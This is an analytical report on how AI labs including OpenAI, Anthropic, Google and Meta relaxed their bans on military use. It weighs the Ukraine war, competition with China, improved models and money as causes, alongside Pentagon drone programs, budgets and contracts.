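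Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the rewrite as clarification of existing rules, prompted partly by misuse the company had observed over the previous year, including weapons development. Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to build guidance or control software for weapons, according to a report in The Verge relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026) ("Anthropic revises its usage policy, bans users from abusing Claude AI models for the first time").

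OpenAI also called its 2024 change a "clarification", but the word is more believable in this case. Someone who writes terminal guidance for a drone was arguably already designing a weapon under the old rule. The new text is also narrower than the old one, so the company gains no new customers from it.

Under the new rules, a small Ukrainian drone company would violate Anthropic's policy if its engineers used Claude to debug the code that keeps a drone locked on a truck, even though they are defending their country. The exception is for governments, so the company would presumably need to work under a government's contract with Anthropic. It could still use Claude for its accounts, because the policy does not exclude entire industries.

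Another new rule covers machines that Claude controls. If a model's output moves a drone or vehicle where people may be present, and no human approves each action, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop the machine. If the connection to Anthropic's service drops, the machine must stop or hold a safe state. A Hornet that loses its connection attacks instead. The weapons clause would exclude the Hornet anyway, but the contrast shows how far ordinary safety engineering is from what an army needs when its signals are jammed.

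### Meta exempts America's allies

Meta once had the broadest ban. The terms for Llama 2, which it released in July 2023, prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage." On November 4, 2024, the company announced that US defense and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama. It soon extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to several more allies in Europe and Asia and to NATO.

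Meta's exception left the ban on military use in the Llama license in place for everyone else. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that widely used American open models would serve the security of the United States and its allies better than Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model.

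Such a license does little to stop users who ignore it. Llama is an open-weight model, so Meta couldn't cut off the Chinese researchers. The exception mainly helped customers who worry about breaking a license, such as a large American contractor with a legal department. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* reports that by May 2025 Meta and Anduril were planning headsets for American soldiers that would run on Llama.

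Meta did not include Ukraine among the countries it named. In late 2024, the license would have allowed an Australian unit, but not a Ukrainian one, to use Llama to translate intercepted calls. Ukraine's omission suggests that sympathy for the country was not behind the change.

### Google drops its list

Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance covered what Google itself would design and deploy, so deleting it changed what the company's own engineers could build. The rule OpenAI deleted had limited what its customers could do.

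On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list of applications it had promised not to pursue. Its new principles do not ban any particular use. They commit the company to "appropriate human oversight" and to aligning its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." The second phrase also appeared in the old list, which prohibited technologies whose purpose violates those principles, but Google now states it as an aim.

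Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape." They wrote that democracies should lead and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security."

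Google deleted more than OpenAI, which had kept a ban on weapons. A Google engineer asked to write targeting software can no longer cite a rule that forbids it. She can still argue that the project lacks proper oversight or breaks international law, but both are much harder to establish than that targeting software is meant to help injure people.

### xAI and Mistral had nothing to delete

xAI's published rules in 2025 prohibited help with biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. They contained no general ban on military customers or on conventional weapons. When the company launched a version of its Grok model for government in July 2025, it had no pledge to withdraw.

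Mistral released its first model in September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone, including the Ukrainian and Russian armies, download the model and use it for any purpose. Mistral's hosted services and some of its later models have their own terms. In February 2025 the company announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes attack drones for Ukraine. Mistral wasn't accused of breaking promises, as OpenAI and Google were, because it had made no promises about military use.

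Judging labs by their reversals makes a company that relaxes a ban on military work look worse than one that never restricted it, even if the first company still has stricter rules.

### What the labs gave as reasons

The labs' stated reasons became more openly political over time. In January 2024, OpenAI cited clarity and cybersecurity. From that October, companies that loosened their rules usually cited the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals in AI, and Meta's Nick Clegg named China as one of those rivals. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI warns against leaving democracies without tools that their adversaries use, and attributes its new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and "the global threat environment."

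That last phrase, like Google's "geopolitical landscape," could well include Ukraine, but it could also mean Taiwan, Iran or Chinese hackers. A company that wanted to cite a popular cause could easily have named Ukraine. When OpenAI listed its new partners in cyber defense in July 2026, it named Poland, Germany, Japan and several others, but not Ukraine.

The labs didn't mention money either. Quartz argued that money was the main reason, since training and running large models costs more than consumers pay for them. Companies have little reason to cite money in an announcement about their values, so the omission is weak evidence that it didn't matter. The same caution applies less strongly to the labs' not mentioning Ukraine, because helping a country under invasion would have been a much easier motive to admit.

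## How did the war change what governments buy, and how did the labs become suppliers?

Labs that dropped their bans on military work still needed a military willing to buy from them. In these years the US military was buying both cheap drones, some of them autonomous, and access to frontier models. Officials routinely cite Ukraine when they request money for drones. They mostly justify buying frontier models as a way to stay ahead of rivals, usually China, and to get staff work done faster.

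The Pentagon is also putting much more money into drones than into the AI labs. In 2025 it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $800 million in total, while it has committed $1.1 billion to a single program for small attack drones.

### Copying Ukraine's drones

The Pentagon had China in mind when it first tried to buy cheap drones in bulk. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to acquire thousands of "attritable" drones, meaning ones cheap enough to lose. They were meant particularly for the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Ukraine had already shown what cheap drones could do in large numbers, so the war may well have influenced the Pentagon's decision to counter China this way.

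According to an opinion article in Defense One (2026), Replicator was struggling by 2025, with no permanent office or steady funding, and members of Congress were criticizing its slow progress. Late that year the Pentagon folded it into a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

The debt to Ukraine is much more explicit in Drone Dominance, a program that grew out of a June 2025 executive order and a July memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) is the transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the program, held on March 5, 2026. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, opened by saying that the war in Ukraine "has forever changed the character of modern warfare." Jack Reed, the senior Democrat, said that drones now cause more than half of all casualties there, and Owen West, the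 Pentagon's senior adviser on the program, made the same point.

Drone Dominance also borrows from how Ukraine buys. The Pentagon usually writes a long list of requirements and pays a company to meet them. Travis Metz, who manages Drone Dominance, described its offer to industry as "if your system performs well, we will buy your units." The Pentagon published prices and quantities in advance and invited 25 companies to bring their drones to Fort Benning, Georgia, where soldiers flew them and scored them on lethality and ease of use. The winners were to share orders for 30,000 small one-way attack drones, to be delivered over five months. Three more rounds will follow at six-month intervals, with larger orders, lower prices and harder tests.

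Wicker said that Congress had already set aside $2.5 billion for small drones in a 2025 law, including just over $1 billion for the smallest, first-person-view kind. He expected the $1 billion to deliver 300,000 drones by 2027, which works out to about $3,500 each. Ukraine built about 300,000 drones every eight weeks in 2024.

American drones are expensive partly because American companies lost the civilian market. Wicker blamed Chinese subsidies and predatory pricing, and said that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones. The senators used Ukraine to explain what the military should buy and China to explain why American factories couldn't yet make it cheaply, so a program like this would be hard to label as a response to just one of the two countries.

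DAWG handles larger attack drones and unmanned boats. Its director, Major General Steven Marks, also took his main example from the war in Ukraine, but from the Russian side. His written statement, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), described Rubicon, a Russian drone unit that buys its own equipment, trains its own operators, and hunts artillery and supply hubs behind Ukrainian lines. He wanted to copy how Russia had organized the unit more than any particular drone. He relied on public reports, which may overstate Rubicon's performance because the unit advertises its successes.

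Days before the hearing, American forces used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, against Iran. Their drone, the Lucas, is a reverse-engineered copy of the Shahed.

Officials soon began to cite Iran instead of Ukraine in their arguments. In May, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, whether the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up with DAWG's growth. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he said the rules needed updating, partly because of "the lessons we learned in Iran." His examples had little to do with the drones over Donetsk. They were autonomous searches for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and an interceptor in space that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch.

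### What happened to the $55 billion?

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, an increase of about 24,000%.

The percentage overstates the planned growth. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said the Pentagon meant to spread most of the money over five years. That would be roughly $11 billion a year, or about 50 times the 2026 figure. Some of the money was probably for existing work, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts," including training and maintenance. The 2026 figure may also be too low a starting point, because Wicker said in March that Congress had already given DAWG significant funding in the 2025 law.

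The Pentagon asked for only $1 billion of this through the ordinary budget. It wanted the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a spending law without opposition votes. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said reconciliation gives the Pentagon more flexibility over when it has to commit the money, which suits technology that changes quickly. But nearly all of DAWG's money then depended on Republicans passing their third such law in about a year, with a House majority of one or two votes.

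| Step | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Received for fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for 2027 in the ordinary budget | $1 billion |
| Requested for 2027 through reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| House Appropriations Committee bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate Appropriations Committee bill, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion |
| Final law for 2027, as of November 23, 2026 | None |

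The committee bills are proposals, so they don't give DAWG any money yet. The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives the Senate figure and spreads the $3 billion across the military services. If the Senate's money comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, DAWG would get about $4 billion, or 7% of what the Pentagon wanted. That would still be almost 18 times its 2026 budget.

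Congress seems very unlikely to approve the reconciliation money. In August, Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) noted that none of the three committee bills then available included any of it. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, later said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported that on November 23 Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for one, and that the ordinary 2027 budget was still unsettled. As of early September, Congress also hadn't passed the separate act that authorizes defense programs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

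Few of the objections were to drones themselves. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for lasting needs with "one-time infusions of cash." Manufacturers won't build a factory for a customer who may have no money next year. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of that money, which also weakens the case for rushing through a much larger sum.

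The financial analyst Byron Callan gave Air & Space Forces Magazine a less flattering explanation. Programs like DAWG's, he said, "don't employ a lot of people who vote," while aircraft production lines in Texas and California do. Michael has said that without reconciliation, the Pentagon might have to give up some of its "exquisite" weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Giving up those weapons would be a better test of how much the Pentagon has learned from Ukraine than requesting new money, because supporters of the existing weapons would lose out.

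So far the war has changed what officials request much more than what Congress has funded. A law already in force funds Drone Dominance, but Congress has mostly ignored the $55 billion request. Many articles still describe that money as if the Pentagon were already spending it.

### The labs start with partners

Frontier labs reached the Pentagon by a different route. Their first big deals, in late 2024, were with companies that already sold to it.

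In November 2024 Anthropic offered its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, which already had access to the government's closed, classified networks. To get that access itself, a lab needs cleared staff, approved data centers and usually years of paperwork. Intelligence analysts who already used Palantir's software could get Claude as a feature of it.

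Lawfare reports that Claude runs on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Lawfare also cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. People can still reject a proposed target, but most of the labs' published rules once prohibited work such as ranking possible strikes.

OpenAI followed in December 2024 by partnering with Anduril to bring its frontier models into the drone market. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* reports that the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and use them to "detect, assess and respond to" aerial attacks in real time.

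A frontier model is too slow to steer an interceptor, so it would more plausibly help earlier, when an operator is deciding which objects to target. Suppose a radar at an air base detects 12 small objects, a camera shows four of them, and a microphone picks up the sound of an engine. A model could combine those reports and suggest which objects are drones and which to deal with first. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, similarly described the aim as helping operators make faster and more accurate decisions under pressure.

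Cheap attack drones became a pressing worry for the American military largely because of the war in Ukraine, so the war probably helped create the market for this product. But neither company mentions the war in the statements Axios quotes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of democratic values and keeping Americans safe, and Axios described the deal in the context of a race with China.

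The companies were also spending more to get the Pentagon's attention. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists studied nine AI companies that either had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that did. Their spending on defense lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon rose by about 60%. Traditional contractors still spend far more on politics. The Army also swore in four technology executives, including Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, to a new "Executive Innovation Corps."

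### Why a $200 million contract may pay much less

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). Many headlines shortened this to "$200 million contracts," leaving out that the figure was a ceiling.

Lawfare describes Anthropic's award as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement. An ordinary Pentagon contract has to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, accounting and ownership of inventions. An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of it. Officials describe a problem, companies propose a prototype, and the two sides negotiate terms much as private firms would. If the prototype works and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can sign a production deal without asking for new bids.

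Companies that have never sold to the government like these agreements because they can sign one without a department of contract lawyers. But less paperwork also means less scrutiny. One expert told the Bulletin that the agreements are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. A company that builds a successful prototype may not have to compete for the much larger order that follows.

The Pentagon wanted to buy faster long before the war in Ukraine. On September 10, 2001, Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, complained that the department's rules were so burdensome that many businesses refused to deal with it. Ukraine gave those already pushing for reform a vivid example of an army that updates its equipment in weeks.

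A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon can spend under an agreement. With a $200 million ceiling, the Pentagon might order a $3 million prototype that summarizes intelligence reports, find that analysts don't trust the summaries, and order nothing else. The company would then get only $3 million. If the analysts liked the prototype, the Pentagon could keep ordering until its orders totaled $200 million, and would then need a new agreement or a higher ceiling to order more.

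The money the Pentagon has earmarked is a better guide than contract ceilings. The Bulletin found that the nine companies it examined had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defense work in the last fiscal year, about 0.6% of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. Their contract ceilings were much higher. The nine include companies, such as Microsoft, that have sold to the military for much longer than the labs have, so the labs' share was probably much smaller.

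### What did the contracts order?

The 2025 announcement didn't specify any missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The Pentagon's AI chief, Doug Matty, said commercial products would speed up the use of AI in warfighting, intelligence, business and office computer systems, which covers nearly everything the Pentagon does. The stated goal was to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own instead of answering one question. Neither Matty's statement nor the opening of the announcement mentions Ukraine.

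The public learned more in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that each company had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting."

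Under these agreements, the labs were to build tools for military tasks, and a clause in all four set up a two-way exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon. By contrast, an army that buys ordinary ChatGPT accounts gets the same product as everyone else, and OpenAI learns little about how the army uses it. A lab that has helped design a military tool can't easily claim ignorance of how the customer uses its model.

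Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep with the department of war" on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts' stated purpose, "military utility," is broader and would also cover a program that schedules truck repairs. The redactions make it hard to tell how much of the work was the kind she described, but her reading is fair for at least part of it, because the Pentagon included warfighting among the uses.

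Biddle writes that the prototypes became the basis for AI tools that now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so a modest prototype agreement can turn into a lasting military role within about a year. The documents include a contract for OpenAI's classified deployment, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

Some specialists thought this was too fast. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 rule change, said that testing and risk assessment normally take significantly longer than the time allowed for these four contracts. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*. The cut to testing is more worrying than the short schedule. A prototype is supposed to be unfinished, so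 a quick start does little harm if somebody tests the result properly before soldiers rely on it, but proper testing is less likely with half the staff.

### ChatGPT for three million people

Most people in the Pentagon will encounter frontier models through GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon announced in February that it would add ChatGPT, but the chatbot became available there only on August 31, 2026, along with xAI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but dropped it in the dispute over whether the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose.

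The work is mostly clerical. The Pentagon described ChatGPT's role as helping with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one suggested use was filling out travel forms. The new models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, so an officer could use GenAI.mil to draft a training schedule but not to sort through a classified list of targets.

Officials still describe the effort in the language of war. One told Vincent that the department was moving "at wartime speed" to deploy new tools "faster than our adversaries can adapt." The same official said that having several models would keep the department from depending on one supplier. The tools could also save a lot of time on paperwork such as travel forms. If each of the military's 3 million employees saved ten minutes a week, the total would be half a million hours a week.

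Senior officials mention China more often when they discuss frontier models in general. At the May hearing, Michael called China "the main adversary" and accused it of copying American models cheaply and stripping out their safeguards. He put the American lead at six to 12 months. An official who believes that has a strong reason to deploy the models quickly, and would have had that reason without the war in Ukraine.

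### Maven gets permanent funding

Maven is the clearest link between Ukraine and the frontier labs. US Army staff used it from 2022 to find Russian targets for Ukraine, and by 2026 it included a frontier model. Maven began as an experiment, but the Bulletin reports that the Pentagon has made Palantir's platform a "program of record," which means the department plans for it in each year's budget. In March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the Maven Smart System was in use across the department.

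Program-of-record status is worth more to a software company than a high contract ceiling, because a prototype ends unless somebody renews it, while officials who want to end a program of record have to argue for cutting something that units already depend on. The status also helps any lab whose model runs inside Maven, though Palantir can switch models much more easily than the Army can find another supplier to replace Palantir.

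The war made Maven easier to sell, since few other products had been used for years against a modern army. The program began in 2017 and the Pentagon kept paying for it after Google left, so it might well have become permanent anyway, but the war most likely made that happen sooner.

NATO also became a customer in March 2025, when its communications agency bought a version of Maven for the command that runs the alliance's operations. NATO said the purchase took six months from setting out the requirement, making it one of the fastest in its history. Russia is the main threat this command plans for, so the purchase is more directly linked to the war than most American purchases are.

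### What Europe bought

European governments generally cite Ukraine more readily than the Pentagon does, because Russia is much closer to them than China is. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 drew heavily on the war. Its plans included a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces by 2027, much as Delta does for Ukraine. The government promised more than £1 billion for it.

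Germany at first bought AI-guided drones mainly for Ukraine. In February 2026 the budget committee of the German parliament approved the German army's own first orders of attack drones from Helsing and a rival company, Stark, worth more than €500 million together. Helsing could offer the army a drone that Ukrainian crews had already flown against Russian jamming.

France has put more emphasis on independence. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the French military access to Mistral's models, running on infrastructure under French control. A French officer who pastes a sensitive report into one of them doesn't have to worry that an American company or the American government could read it or cut off the service. France would have this concern without the war, but doubts about American support for Ukraine have increased it.

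In February 2025, the European companies Mistral and Helsing announced a partnership similar to the one between OpenAI and Anduril two months earlier. In both cases, a lab that builds language models moved into military work through a company that builds drones. Mistral and Helsing said they would develop models that help military systems interpret their surroundings and communicate with human operators.

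## Was Ukraine the cause of the labs' turn to defense?

The war in Ukraine was probably a minor cause of the frontier labs' turn to defense. It mattered more to Palantir, which could demonstrate software it was already selling to armies, and most to the companies that build small attack drones and interceptors. Many accounts group all these companies together as "Silicon Valley," which makes the war look more important to OpenAI and Google than the evidence suggests.

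If the war caused the labs' turn to defense, then without it they would have kept their bans on military work or dropped them much later. That cannot be tested directly, but the dates of the rule changes, the reasons the companies gave and what they did for Ukraine all provide evidence.

### How the war could have reached the labs

The war could have changed a lab's thinking even if the lab never sold anything to Ukraine, for example by proving that commercial technology works in battle. Sheera Frenkel reported in a 2025 New York Times article, reprinted by San Jose Inside, that engineers and executives said they realized after the wars in Ukraine and Gaza that the most technologically advanced military would win the next war. This is the most direct testimony that Ukraine changed minds in the industry. But the article doesn't name these people or their employers, and they were explaining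 their change of mind after it had become fashionable.

The war also gave less evidence about frontier models than about Starlink, cheap drones and small vision models, which worked under fire. Watching a drone lock onto a truck tells a general very little about whether ChatGPT can summarize an intelligence report.

The war in Ukraine could also have made defense work respectable to staff. Many engineers would find helping a democracy resist an invasion easier to defend than helping the US military find targets for drone strikes in Somalia. Employees' demands have become narrower. In 2018 Google's staff told the company that it "should not be in the business of war." In 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed a letter that, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked their leaders to refuse only domestic mass surveillance and killing without human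 oversight. But many Google employees still object to any military work, and more than 600 signed a separate letter against it that year.

It is much less clear that Ukraine made staff more willing to accept defense work. In December 2024, OpenAI employees used internal forums to question the company's deal with the drone maker Anduril. They asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against aircraft with people aboard, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. Executives replied that elected governments needed advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Ukraine, a democracy under attack by drones almost every night, would have been a strong example. The Decoder's account, which draws on messages the Washington Post reviewed, doesn't mention anyone citing it, though a short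 article could easily have left that out. In March 2026, an OpenAI employee said many colleagues accepted working with the government because of competition with China, according to KQ2, a Missouri television station.

The war also created demand from armies that studied it. American officials cited Ukraine when they asked for money for drones, but mostly cited China and office work when they bought frontier models. This demand therefore reached drone companies much more than labs.

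The labs' new partners are a more plausible link between the war and the labs' turn to defense. Palantir and Anduril grew during the war, and they brought Anthropic and OpenAI into military work in late 2024. Albon (2024) reported that by then Anduril had a $250 million contract to deliver 500 of its Roadrunner anti-drone systems and had just won $100 million to expand Lattice Mesh, its network for sharing military data. The war had helped convince the Pentagon that it needed defenses against drones, and a language model could be useful on a network like Lattice Mesh. But nearly every large software company was adding language models to its products in 2023 and 2024, so Palantir would very likely have wanted them even without the war.

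### What lab leaders have said about Ukraine

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come closest to giving the war as a reason. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that Anthropic supplies AI to American and allied defense agencies so that democracies can resist autocracies, and he gave especially high priority to defending countries under attack, such as Ukraine. The next month, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and cited those used in Ukraine as an example.

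There is little reason to doubt that Amodei means it, but he wrote both passages more than a year and a half after Anthropic made its first exceptions for government agencies. Anthropic's June 2024 announcement of those exceptions doesn't mention Ukraine. In February, Amodei's praise for Ukraine's drones also served a different argument, showing that he didn't object to weapons as such before he explained why Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The drones he praised mostly run on small vision models that Anthropic had no part in developing.

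The Decoder notes that critics of the January essay suspected commercial motives, pointing to Anthropic's Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. These deals did give Anthropic a commercial interest in the position Amodei was defending, but he might have taken the same position without that interest.

Sam Altman of OpenAI talks about democracy in more general terms. In July 2024 he published an opinion article in the Washington Post that described a race to lead in AI between the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other, according to GZERO Media (2024). Russia is in that race more because it is an autocracy than because of its AI companies, which are far behind. In April 2025 Altman said OpenAI wanted to support "the U.S. and our allies to uphold democratic values around the world." Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Won’t Rule Out Helping Pentagon on AI Weapons*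 (2025) reported that when he was asked that month about helping the Pentagon build a weapons platform, he replied, "I will never say never, because the world could get really weird." He didn't expect to help build one in the foreseeable future.

Google and Meta didn't mention Ukraine when they changed their rules. Google's *Responsible AI*, the February 2025 post that announced its new principles, refers to global competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) gave Meta's case for opening its Llama models to the military. He argued that one open-source standard for AI would probably spread around the world, as Linux had, and that it should be American rather than Chinese.

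The clearest allusion to the war in Frenkel's article comes from Raj Shah of Shield Capital, which funds defense startups. "You have bad authoritarians out there who don't believe in borders," he said. That sounds very much like a description of Vladimir Putin, but Shield Capital had no ban on military work to lift.

Companies' actions toward Ukraine are better evidence than their statements. Cloud companies and Palantir helped Ukraine early in the war. A lab that had changed its rules for Ukraine's sake would probably have tried to help too, but there is no public record of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta offering Ukraine's army a frontier model, and Meta's exception for allies left Ukraine out.

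### Labs were still writing bans during the war

OpenAI didn't lift its ban on military use until 685 days after the invasion. The restrictions that labs added during the war are even harder to reconcile with the theory that Ukraine changed their minds. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, almost 17 months into the war, with terms that prohibited military use. By then, the public had seen more than a year of footage of drones destroying Russian tanks. Anthropic's September 2023 policy prohibited weapons work and "battlefield management." OpenAI may also have written its explicit ban after the invasion.

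The delay alone can't rule Ukraine out, because the war's lessons may have taken time to sink in. Drones caused less than a tenth of casualties in 2022 and most of them by 2025, so an executive who followed the war closely might not have been impressed until 2024. But if the lessons had been sinking in for two years, the labs should have mentioned the war in the explanations they published in 2024 and early 2025, and they didn't.

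The changes also came within about 13 months of each other, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosening their rules between January 2024 and February 2025. The war had already been going on for almost two years when the first change came, so something must have been different in those months.

The models had become much better. In February 2022 OpenAI was selling versions of GPT-3, which made so many mistakes that few officers would have trusted it with an intelligence report. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Once a model can summarize reports and write working code, armies start asking for it, and a company that bans military use begins to lose customers.

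Some labs have themselves pointed to improved AI capabilities as an explanation. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that Anthropic planned to widen the national security uses it allowed. Claude had been limited to tasks such as analyzing cyber threats, and the plan would let customers like the Pentagon use it to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. A person familiar with the plan said that more capable and reliable models had made it possible to support such uses safely. OpenAI listed changes in AI capabilities first among the reasons for its 2026 principles. Amodei used the same reasoning to justify a limit when he wrote that frontier models weren't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

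Better models explain why armies approached the labs in 2024 and not in 2022, but not why the labs agreed, since a company can refuse to sell a useful product to a customer it dislikes. Competition probably helped persuade them. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Frenkel that "these Silicon Valley companies are hyper competitive" and that in their hurry to enter defense "there isn't a lot of pausing to think." After OpenAI lifted its ban on military work, a rival that kept its own would mostly have been sending the Pentagon to OpenAI.

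### Competition with China

The labs mostly talk about China, or about authoritarian rivals in general. Gizmodo tied Meta's announcement to a more immediate trigger, the news of the Chinese military tool built on Llama. That news was embarrassing for Meta because the US government wasn't supposed to use Llama for military purposes.

The timing also counts against rivalry with China as the cause. China was already America's main technological rival in 2018, when Google promised not to build weapons, and in 2023, when Meta banned military use. If the labs' two-year delay is a reason to dismiss Ukraine, the longer delay is at least as strong a reason to dismiss China. But the rivalry in AI intensified as Chinese models improved, which supports the case for China. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and Google dropped its weapons pledge 15 days later.

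But January 20 was also the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, so the date can't show which event mattered to Google, if either did. A company of Google's size may well have been drafting new principles for months.

The argument from China is also convenient for the labs, because it appeals to both American parties and supports things they want anyway, such as light regulation and fast construction of data centers. Tianyu Fang writes in *Silicon Valley Goes To War* that the patriotism in Silicon Valley may be genuine but is "nonetheless self-serving." He points out that there is no definitive evidence that Beijing is giving top priority to the race to human-level AI that many American executives describe. But if Altman and Amodei sincerely think China is racing, that belief could have moved them toward defense work even if it is mistaken.

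OpenAI's executives and at least one of its ordinary employees gave this kind of reason in private as well as in public, which makes it more credible. China was very likely a larger cause than Ukraine for the American labs, but the slogan that democracies must stay ahead applies to both, and some people at the labs surely had both in mind.

### How much money was at stake?

The Pentagon's direct payments were small for companies of this size. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, it gave up more than the Pentagon could have paid it under the whole agreement. The figure is Amodei's own, and he used it to show how patriotic the company was. Even so, it seems unlikely that Anthropic entered defense mainly for the value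 of that one contract.

Defense is a much larger part of the business for specialists. Palantir earned a record $903 million from defense in 2025 and Anduril earned a record $912 million, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York.

The labs had more to gain indirectly. Their data centers need enormous amounts of electricity, land and chips, which the government can make easier or harder to get. When OpenAI welcomed the White House memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, it singled out the parts about chips, power and data centers before discussing what it could do for the military. On his second day in office in 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in American data centers, 2,500 times the ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. A company with such plans has good reason to be useful to the government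 even if the military work barely makes a profit.

The need for capital can also weaken a lab's commitment to its principles. Fang quotes a July 2025 memo in which Amodei justified seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on." The memo was about investors, not armies, but it shows how a lab's leaders reason when a principle limits the money they can raise.

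Investors had meanwhile become keen on defense, though estimates of how keen differ by a factor of about ten.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase, quoted by Fang | Venture investment in US defense-tech startups | About $3 billion in 2024, more than ten times the 2019 figure |
| McKinsey, quoted by San Jose Inside | Venture investment in defense-related companies | $31 billion in 2024, up 33% |
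| PitchBook, quoted by the Bulletin | Venture investment in defense technology | About $27 billion in 2024 and $49 billion in 2025 |

The firms' figures probably differ because each firm defines defense differently, and a loose definition can include a satellite company or a maker of industrial software. All three firms agree that investment rose quickly. Their figures can't establish why, because the growth Crunchbase measured began in 2019, and Anduril and Palantir were raising money well before the invasion.

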